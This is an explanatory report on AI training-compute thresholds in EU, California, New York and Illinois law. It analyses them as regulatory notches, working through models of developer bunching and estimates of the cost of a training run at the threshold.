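# Compute reporting thresholds as regulatory notches: do they act like taxes on AI training?

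## What does a training-compute threshold require of a developer who crosses it?

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence model once the computation used to train it exceeds a fixed number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. California sets one at 10^26, as do New York and Illinois in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers use computation because they want a test that developers can apply early. A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists.

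These laws allow larger models but impose a cost on developers who cross the threshold. A regulatory cost is an implicit tax when it changes people's choices the way a tax would, even if no money goes to the state. Developers might accept the cost, or they might trim their models to stay just below the threshold. Which to expect depends on what the laws count toward the threshold and what they require of developers who cross it.

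### How much computation goes into a model

The models at issue are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips in a data center pass text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. A big run goes through trillions of tokens over weeks or months.

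A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with training compute but measures speed.

Hardly anyone counts the operations one by one. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple formula gets close:

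C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from processing the token, when the chips multiply each parameter by some value and add the result to a running sum. Working out how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. Many recent models are not dense and use only some of their parameters on any given token. For those, N is the number of parameters used per token, which can be a small fraction of the total.

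Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model, in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. That is almost four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

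Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. If 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 70 days (6.05 million seconds), the total is 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.05 million, or about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The 40 percent is realistic because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

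Both methods are approximate. An error of 20 percent would not change which thresholds a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP crosses, because the nearest one is much further away than that, but it could for a run estimated at 9.5 × 10^24. The laws also have their own rules on which operations count toward the total, and these are more complicated than the formula.

### The European line at 10^25

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Its rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, known in the Act as a provider, wherever the company is based. Article 53 sets basic duties for every provider, who must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply well below 10^25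 FLOP, so they are not part of the cost of crossing that threshold.

A developer who crosses the threshold faces a further set of duties, which apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that comes with the most capable models. The current wording is in *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

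Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the class, and the provider can try to rebut it. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission could still add its model, so stopping short is worth somewhat less than it would be if compute alone decided the matter.

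Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or within two weeks of when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows this from the plan, so the two weeks can start before most of the training is done. With its notification, the provider may submit arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the burden of showing this is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it current, so crossing the threshold becomes public.

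A provider in this position takes on four added duties under the European Union's *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model by standardized methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
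- to keep the model and the hardware it sits on secure against theft and attack.

Crossing the threshold places a less visible burden on developers of free and open-source models. The Act exempts them from keeping technical documentation and supplying information to downstream businesses, unless the model carries systemic risk. A developer who loses this exemption by crossing 10^25 takes on those Article 53 duties as well as the Article 55 ones.

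The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to meet the duties. Under the Act as passed in 2024, models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

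The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a firm that depends on one leading model, this may be a bigger threat than the fine. A provider risks the fine by breaking the rules, intentionally or through negligence, so a developer that crosses the threshold and complies with the Act owes no fine.

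The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the compute threshold unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the presumption at 10^25 and shows no amendment to that article. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the package came into force that day, and its most significant change for most businesses was to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act to keep pace with better algorithms and hardware.

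### The American lines at 10^26

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Developers training a model with more operations than that had to report to the Department of Commerce on their training activities, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order applied to developers regardless of their revenue, and it required only reports; they did not need approval to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

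By then the same threshold had appeared in export law. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, was mostly about who could buy advanced chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model was closed if its developer had not published the weights. The rule did not restrict training itself. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it.

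With both federal rules gone, the states took over regulation. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the only American threshold in force as of early December 2026. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 has two tiers, and the difference between them is large. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or has started such a run and intends to finish it. The status can therefore apply before the model exists, as can the European duty to notify. With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short transparency report, which need only give a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on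 use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employee whistleblowers.

The heavier duties apply only if the developer is also a "large frontier developer", meaning that its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, from cybersecurity to the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30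 days. In its transparency reports, it must summarize its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue a firm of any size. A startup with $50 million in revenue that trains a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP has duties under the law but faces no civil penalty for neglecting its transparency report, so crossing 10^26 FLOP in California costs companies of that size almost nothing.

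Legislators deliberately lowered that cost as the bill moved along. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions to opponents: legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027, which the legislature need not adopt.

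New York also softened its law. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They bring the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original version used a compute-based test to identify large developers, which the amendments replaced with the $500 million revenue test. The amendments also made the penalties a tenth of what they had been: a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million (previously $10 million), and each later one at most $3 million (previously $30 million).

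The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of California's duties, but it is stricter in places. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including reporting requirements. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's identity, office locations, owners and contacts, and the section gives the office no power to reject a company that has filed a complete statement and paid. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

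That payment is the closest thing to a tax in any of these laws, but the statute ties it to the office's operating expenses, and a larger training run does not by itself increase the amount owed.

Illinois was the third state, and Governor Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million test, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee from January 1, 2027, and publish a framework from January 1, 2028.

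Illinois stands apart in requiring an outside audit, a provision California had dropped, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can insist on precautions such as on-site reading and limits on note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the same bill, sets the same penalties as New York: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

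In all three states, much of the burden falls on the company rather than on each model. A large developer writes one framework and, in Illinois, pays for one audit a year, however many models it has above 10^26. Each additional model adds a transparency report and the risk assessments that go into it, so the first crossing adds the most work. The European rules apply more model by model, with a separate notification and evaluation for each, although a provider can presumably reuse many of its methods.

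The federal government has opposed these state laws without replacing them. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 includes a clause that yields to any federal law that preempts it. Even so, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement among the states that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discussed how California should implement SB 53 and what the federal government might learn from it.

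Drafts of a federal law circulated during 2026, amid a dispute over whether the US threshold should stay at 10^26. Drafts have no legal force, so for now developers in the United States have only state laws to consider.

| Rule | Line (operations) | Second condition | Duties above the line | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None; the provider may rebut the presumption | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
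| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Reports to the Commerce Department | None in the order itself | Not in force since January 20, 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | More than 10^26 | Weights not public | License to export the weights | General export-control penalties | Never enforced; rescission announced May 13, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: framework, risk summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since January 1, 2026 |
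| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | As California, plus disclosure statement and share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | As New York, plus yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill), large developers only | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

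The requirements in the table range from a web page with a contact address to a yearly audit, but no regulator listed can refuse a training run because it is too big. The Commission can have a model taken off the European market, but only for a risk or a breach, and the number of FLOP alone is neither. The Commerce Department could have denied a license under the Diffusion Framework, but the developer would still have had its model and could have sold it throughout the American market. Under every one of these rules, a company may train with 10^27 FLOP if it accepts the duties that come with it.

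## What is a notch, and how does it change the choice of how much to train?

A notch is a point where total cost jumps as a quantity crosses a line. The compute thresholds are notches. A developer that trains a model with exactly 10^25 FLOP stays outside the EU's presumption of systemic risk, while one that uses slightly more takes on all the extra duties at once. Economists who study notches look at what happens when people can choose the quantity themselves.

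An AI developer that would ideally train a model slightly over the threshold can shrink the training run to stay under it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the developer would lose by training less and how much the duties above the threshold would cost.

### Taxes, kinks, notches and caps

Suppose the computation for a training run exactly at the threshold costs $10 million. A government could burden larger runs in several ways. Under a proportional tax, developers pay the same percentage on every unit of compute. At a kink, the cost of each further unit changes but the total cost does not jump, as when a tax applies only to compute beyond the threshold. At a notch, the total cost jumps. A cap is a limit that nobody may exceed at any price.

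| Rule | Charge on a $9 million run | On a $10 million run | On a $10.1 million run | On a $20 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional tax of 10% | $900,000 | $1 million | $1.01 million | $2 million |
| Kink: 10% on compute beyond the line | None | None | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Notch: $1 million for crossing | None | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap at the line | None | None | Forbidden | Forbidden |

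The kink and the notch in this example cost the developer of a $20 million run the same amount. They differ most just past the line, where the last $100,000 of compute adds $10,000 to the bill under the kink and $1 million under the notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of research on both, describes a kink as a break in the slope of the set of options open to someone and a notch as a break in its level.

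Tax systems have many notches. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50 percent of up to $2,000 in deposits, but at $30,001 the rate fell to 20 percent, so the extra dollar of income could cost them $600. Slemrod calls a notch "pure" if the cost of each further unit is the same on both sides of the line. An impure example is the 2010 property tax in one zone of Jerusalem, which charged 40.68 shekels per square meter for apartments of up to 120 square meters and 54.70 for larger ones, with the higher rate applied to the whole floor area. The bill jumped by about 1,682 shekels at the line, and each further square meter also cost more. The compute laws are close to pure notches, since their duties do not increase with each further FLOP.

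Slemrod also mentions a paperwork notch: American corporations with more than $10 million in assets must file a detailed form reconciling the profits in their accounts with their taxable income. Slemrod argues that notches are inevitable where a rule has no natural halfway version, and much of what the AI laws require is like this. A legislature can phase in a tax rate, but it is hard to see how to phase in a duty to notify the Commission.

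Caps appear in proposals for international agreements on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify thresholds, and distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a license or monitoring. Three proposals have both kinds. Two of these would regulate training from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it from 10^27, and the third would regulate it from 10^22 and prohibit it from 10^24. A licensing rule is a notch if anyone who meets the conditions gets a license, and the size of the notch is the cost of meeting them. The more often the authority refuses licenses, the closer the rule comes to a cap.

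### Where the theory comes from

For a long time, economists mostly treated notches as mistakes. The standard example was a welfare program that withdrew a whole benefit once a household's income passed a limit, which gave people near the limit a strong reason not to earn more. In *Notches*, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 1985, Blinder and Rosen (1984) agreed about welfare but argued that economists had dismissed notches too quickly elsewhere. Their main example was charitable giving, where a government can subsidize every dollar people give or pay a fixed sum to anyone who gives more than a certain amount.

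Blinder and Rosen simulated 499 people with equal incomes and different degrees of interest in giving. A 20 percent subsidy on every dollar raised total donations from 24.3 to 30.5 units and cost the treasury 6.1 units. A well-placed notch produced the same donations for 2.6 units, because the government no longer paid people who gave little or who barely changed what they gave. But the notch caused a larger total loss from distorted choices, 1.19 units against 0.62 under the ordinary subsidy. When the notch was set very low, the government had to pay almost everyone a large grant to reach the same total donations, at a cost of 81.9 units. Slemrod, however, concludes that notches are worse than smooth schedules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice.

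Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed a fuller theory of behavior on each side of the line in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. They studied the income tax in Pakistan, where moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on all of a person's income, including the part below the line. Their model starts with a population whose earnings are spread smoothly, then adds a notch. People who earned less than the line carry on as before. People who earned slightly more are better off cutting back to the line, up to some higher income at which a person is indifferent between cutting back and paying the higher tax. People who earned more than that stay above the line. How far this cutoff is above the line depends on the size of the jump in tax and on how readily people adjust their earnings.

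No published work appears to have applied this theory to compute thresholds. The closest is an informal remark by two lawyers, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*. They suggest that developers might train models "only up to the FLOPs threshold" to avoid regulation, and worry that the models would be more error-prone as a result. They do not consider how large a run a developer would be willing to cut back, a question that notch theory is well suited to answer. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a formal result about a different kind of threshold. There the regulator rewards every developer whose model reaches a minimum level of compliance. This reward creates a notch, and developers respond by raising compliance just enough to reach the minimum.

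### One developer's choice

The following calculation adapts the theory to a single developer deciding how much compute, C, to use to train one model. The functional forms are made up for illustration, and the calculation leaves out rivals, who can change the value of a training run of a given size.

We assume the finished model is worth a × ln C to the developer, where a is a sum of money and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of compute then adds the same value, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Diminishing returns of some kind are realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, reports that training compute is a good guide to how well a model predicts the next token but a poor guide to its performance on any single task. Nobody knows the exact relation between compute and revenue,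 and the logarithm is a convenient guess.

Compute costs p per unit. With no threshold, the developer chooses C to make a × ln C − pC as large as possible. One more unit adds a/C in value and p in cost, so it keeps adding compute until the two are equal:

C0 = a / p

The developer's preferred run, C0, costs p × C0 = a, so a is the budget it would choose if there were no line.

A threshold at C* adds a crossing cost F, which is everything the developer pays or loses because the run passes the threshold. If the developer's preferred run, C0, is at or below C*, nothing changes. If C0 is above C*, the developer has two sensible choices: train at C0 and accept F, or stop exactly at C*. Any size in between would still incur F and be worth less than C0, and any size below C* would give up more compute without saving anything further.

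By stopping at the line, the developer loses a × ln(C0/C*) in value and saves p × (C0 − C*) on compute. Let x = C0/C*, the preferred run as a multiple of the line, and let K = p × C*, the cost of a run at the line. Since a = p × C0 = xK, the net loss from stopping is:

xK ln x − K(x − 1) = K(x ln x − x + 1)

The developer stops at the line if this is smaller than F, or in other words if:

x ln x − x + 1 < F/K

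So the decision depends on two ratios: the size of the preferred run relative to the threshold, and the cost of crossing it relative to the cost of a run at the threshold.

Suppose the line K is $10 million and the cost of crossing it, F, is $1 million. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real law. A developer that wants to spend $13 million has x = 1.3. If it stops at the line, it saves $3 million on compute and loses about $3.41 million in value. The net loss of $410,000 is less than the $1 million it would pay to cross, so it stops. A developer that wants to spend $16 million would have a net loss of about $1.52 million if it stopped, so it crosses. A developer that wants to spend about $14.8 million would do equally well either way.

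In general, the highest x at which a developer still stops is:

- about 1.145 if F is 1 percent of K;
- about 1.48 if F is 10 percent of K;
- e, or about 2.72, if F is equal to K.

At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a crossing cost F of 10 percent of K would lead developers to stop at the threshold if their preferred runs were between 10^25 and 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is far outside that range. F would have to be about 2.3 times K for a developer that preferred a run of that size to stop at the threshold.

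### Why a small cost moves a wide range of runs

A crossing cost of only 1 percent is enough to make a developer give up about an eighth of its planned compute, because the first units it gives up are worth barely more than their price. At the developer's preferred size, the last unit of compute brings in just what the developer pays for it, so dropping that unit loses nothing on balance. The next unit down is worth very slightly more than its price, and the one below that slightly more again.

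In the $10 million example, a developer whose preferred run is 5 percent over the line loses only about $12,000 by stopping there. At 10 percent over, it loses about $48,000, and at 20 percent about $188,000. Each time the distance doubles, the loss roughly quadruples. For distances that are not too large, x ln x − x + 1 is close to (x − 1)²/2, and setting this equal to F/K gives a rule of thumb for the width of the affected range:

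x − 1 ≈ √(2F/K)

When F/K is 1 percent, the rule gives 14.1 percent, compared with an exact answer of 14.5 percent. When F/K is 10 percent, it gives 45 percent instead of 48 percent. For larger ratios, the rule is too rough to use.

Because of the square root, making a threshold's duties cheaper shrinks the affected range less than proportionally, which makes it harder to render the threshold harmless this way. If legislators cut F from 10 percent of K to 0.1 percent, a hundredfold cut, the range shrinks only from 48 percent above the line to about 4.5 percent.

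The width also depends on how much a developer cuts its compute when the price rises. The logarithm implies a strong response, an elasticity of one, which means that a developer facing a 1 percent higher price would use about 1 percent less compute. For another elasticity, ε, the rule of thumb becomes √(2εF/K). A developer that cut its compute by only a quarter of a percent after the same price rise would have an affected range half as wide. A company might respond this weakly if its product needs a model of a particular size and it has little use for a smaller one.

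### The implicit tax

The crossing cost can be expressed as an implicit tax rate by dividing it by the value of the extra compute the developer gets. Kleven and Waseem do the same for taxpayers when they divide the jump in tax by the amount a person reduces their income. In the example, a run 1 percent over the line adds $100,000 of compute and brings duties that cost $1 million.

| Size of the run | Compute beyond the line | Crossing cost | Implicit tax on compute beyond the line |
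|---|---|---|---|
| 1% over the line | $100,000 | $1 million | 1,000% |
| 10% over | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| 48% over | $4.8 million | $1 million | About 21% |
| 10 times the line | $90 million | $1 million | About 1.1% |

No single tax rate describes a compute threshold, because the same duties amount to a prohibitive tax on a developer just over the threshold and a trivial one on a developer well past it.

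A notch also differs from an ordinary tax at the same average rate. Suppose the government replaced the $1 million charge with a 21 percent tax on every dollar of compute beyond the line, which is a kink. The developer that wanted a $14.8 million run would pay about the same if it went ahead unchanged, but it would instead cut the run to about $12.2 million and pay tax on the part beyond $10 million. Only developers whose preferred runs were no more than 21 percent above the line would cut back to it. At a notch, a Partial cut like this would not reduce the charge, since a developer pays the full $1 million for the first FLOP over the line. Kleven and Waseem warn that a researcher who treats a notch as a kink will overestimate how sensitive people are to tax.

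Far above the line, the crossing cost F is a lump sum, a charge that does not vary with the size of the run. A developer planning a $100 million run still compares the last dollar of compute with the value it brings. F changes neither, so the developer trains the same amount as before and makes $1 million less.

A lump sum can still affect whether a developer goes ahead at all. If a developer expects to earn $800,000 from offering a model in Europe, European duties that cost $1 million are a reason to stay out of that market. They are not necessarily a reason to train a smaller model, because the company can sell the large one elsewhere. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds. They note that the rules could make such models less attractive to release, in which case their forecast would be too high. In the tax version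 of the theory, Kleven and Waseem expect people to stop working altogether only when notches are very large. They also expect this to be rare just above the line, where people can more easily cut back slightly. The same should hold for a developer whose preferred run is only slightly above the threshold.

### A spike, a gap and no change far above

The counterfactual distribution is how training runs would be spread by size if the line did not exist. In theory, developers' individual choices lead to bunching, meaning more runs at or just below the line than in that distribution. Economists call the surplus the excess mass. There should also be a gap above the line, or missing mass, because developers have scaled those runs back to the line or just below it. With F at 10 percent of K, the gap would stretch from the line to 1.48 times the line. Runs larger than that should be as common as they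 would be without the line, apart from any that developers have abandoned.

The other kinds of rule would leave different patterns. A proportional tax would make all runs somewhat smaller, without a spike. A kink would produce a spike but no gap, since some developers who would otherwise have trained more would settle just above the line. A cap that developers obeyed would keep every run at or below the line, including those that would otherwise have been a hundred times its size. A cluster just under a threshold is therefore weak evidence about which kind of rule caused it, and the pattern of runs above the line is more informative.

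For income tax, the theory makes a stronger prediction about the gap, which is that nobody should choose to earn just over the line, whatever their preferences. Suppose people keep 90 cents of each dollar they earn, and crossing the line costs them an extra $900. Anyone who earns less than $1,000 over the line works more than a person exactly at the line but takes home less. Any people found in that range must be misinformed or unable to adjust. Compute thresholds have no such range. A developer 1 percent over the line pays more, but it also gets a larger model, and it might have an unusual reason to want that exact size. A single model just above 10^25 would therefore not show that its developer had ignored the law or made a mistake.

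Over time, a notch can change outcomes even far above the line. The prediction that it won't is based on treating each choice separately. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied a Finnish payroll tax that rose by about 2.5 percentage points once a firm's yearly capital depreciation passed €50,500. They found a shortage of firms even at more than eight times that level of depreciation. A firm that holds back this year starts next year from a lower base, and the effect accumulates. If 10 percent of small firms outgrow a line each year and 10 percent of large ones shrink back below it, half of all firms will end up large. If the line deters a fifth of the firms that would have grown past it, the share of large firms eventually falls to about 44 percent.

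Something similar could happen to an AI developer that stops at the line, earns less from the smaller model and then has less to spend on the next one. The effect should be brief for the leading companies. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a developer's preferred training run would grow from the line to 1.48 times the line in about three months, after which the developer would rather cross the line than stop at it. A company whose budget grows slowly could stay in the affected range for years.

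### What would blur the pattern

The illustration assumes that a developer can hit the threshold exactly. In practice, it might not know how much compute the regulator will count. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure training compute across different kinds of models. They also estimate that developers typically know whether a run will exceed the threshold only one to three weeks before the start of final pre-training, the long first phase that uses most of the compute.

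Suppose the official count is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 percent of the developer's own. F is again 10 percent of K, and the preferred run is 1.2 times the line. If the developer aims exactly at the line, it has an even chance of crossing by accident, so its expected crossing cost is 5 percent of K, on top of the 1.9 percent it loses by training less than it wanted. It loses less, 4.2 percent in total, if it aims about 9 percent below the line, where it is sure to stay under. Developers with better measurements would leave smaller margins, so the spike would spread out into a low hump some way below the line. The need for a margin also makes stopping less attractive to developers with larger plans. In this example, those who prefer runs above about 1.37 times the line would now cross, compared with 1.48 times before.

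Taxpayers in Pakistan seem to have had little trouble of this kind, since Kleven and Waseem found them bunched sharply at the line. Many others stayed just above it even though they would have gained by moving below, which Kleven and Waseem attribute to inattention and the effort of changing. A developer that has already reserved its chips and fixed its training plan could likewise stay just above a compute threshold, and such cases would partly fill the gap there.

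In Europe, stopping below the line is also less certain to avoid F than the illustration assumes, because the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk. If a developer puts the chance of this at 20 percent, stopping saves it only 80 percent of F on average. With F at 10 percent of K, the affected range would then end at about 1.43 times the line.

People may also avoid a threshold without cutting back. Slemrod repeats an anecdote from Jerusalem about buyers who avoid the higher property tax by buying two adjacent apartments, each under 120 square meters, and knocking down the wall between them. Whether an AI developer can do something similar depends on how the law counts compute.

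The largest complication in the American laws is that a company pays much of the cost, such as writing its safety framework, only once. For later models, F is therefore only the cost that each model adds. Suppose that of the $1 million in the example, $900,000 is a one-time cost to the company and $100,000 is a cost for each model. A developer with no model above the line would cut a planned run back to the line if it were up to 1.48 times that size. Once the developer has crossed the line, F for the next run is only 1 percent of K, so it would cut back only runs of up to 1.145 times the line.

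A company planning several runs may cross the line even when no single run would justify it. Stopping a run with x = 1.3 at the line costs about $410,000, while crossing with it costs $1 million, so a developer planning only one such run would stop. A developer planning four would lose $1.64 million by stopping them all but pay $1.3 million to cross with all four, so it would cross. A company that expects to do a much larger run next year also has less reason to stop, because it will have to pay the company-wide part of the cost anyway, and stopping this year's run would only postpone that expense. If bunching occurs under the American laws, it is therefore most likely among companies that are close to the line for the first time and have no larger run planned soon.

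## How large is the cost of crossing, compared with the cost of the run?

The $10 million run and the $1 million crossing cost in the earlier examples were invented. A realistic figure for K is fairly easy to find, because companies rent out AI chips by the hour. F is harder to find, because few people have tried to estimate it, and most of them were estimating the cost of draft rules that legislators later changed. By these rough estimates, F is about 5 percent of K at the European threshold and about half a percent at the American one.

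### What a run at the line costs

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a run is to multiply the chip-hours it needs by the hourly rent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did this for Nvidia's H100 chip in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* Clark assumed a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, of which a well-run cluster achieves 40 percent. At that rate, one chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, and a run of 10^25 operations takes 3.47 million chip-hours, which costs $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the cost to $10.4 million at the European threshold of 10^25 operations and $104 million at the American threshold of 10^26.

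Rents have gone up since then. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 from an index of actual deals, and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Clark's peak speed is also rather high, because it applies to 8-bit numbers, and an H100 is only about half as fast with the more precise 16-bit format. Nvidia's newer B200 manages about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its price at $9.52 an hour in late November.

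| Chip, number format and hourly rent | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | K at 10^25 | K at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, $2.74 | 3.47 million | $9.5 million | $95 million |
| H100, 16-bit, $2.74 | 6.94 million | $19 million | $190 million |
| H100, 16-bit, $3.53 | 6.94 million | $24.5 million | $245 million |
| B200, 16-bit, $9.52 | 3.09 million | $29 million | $294 million |

All four rows assume that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed and leave out Clark's allowance for failures. Round figures of $20 million and $200 million are reasonable working values for K, but a particular developer's true cost could be 50 percent lower or higher. Prices are also changing. EconoTimes reported that H100 and B200 rents were rising in the last week of November, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

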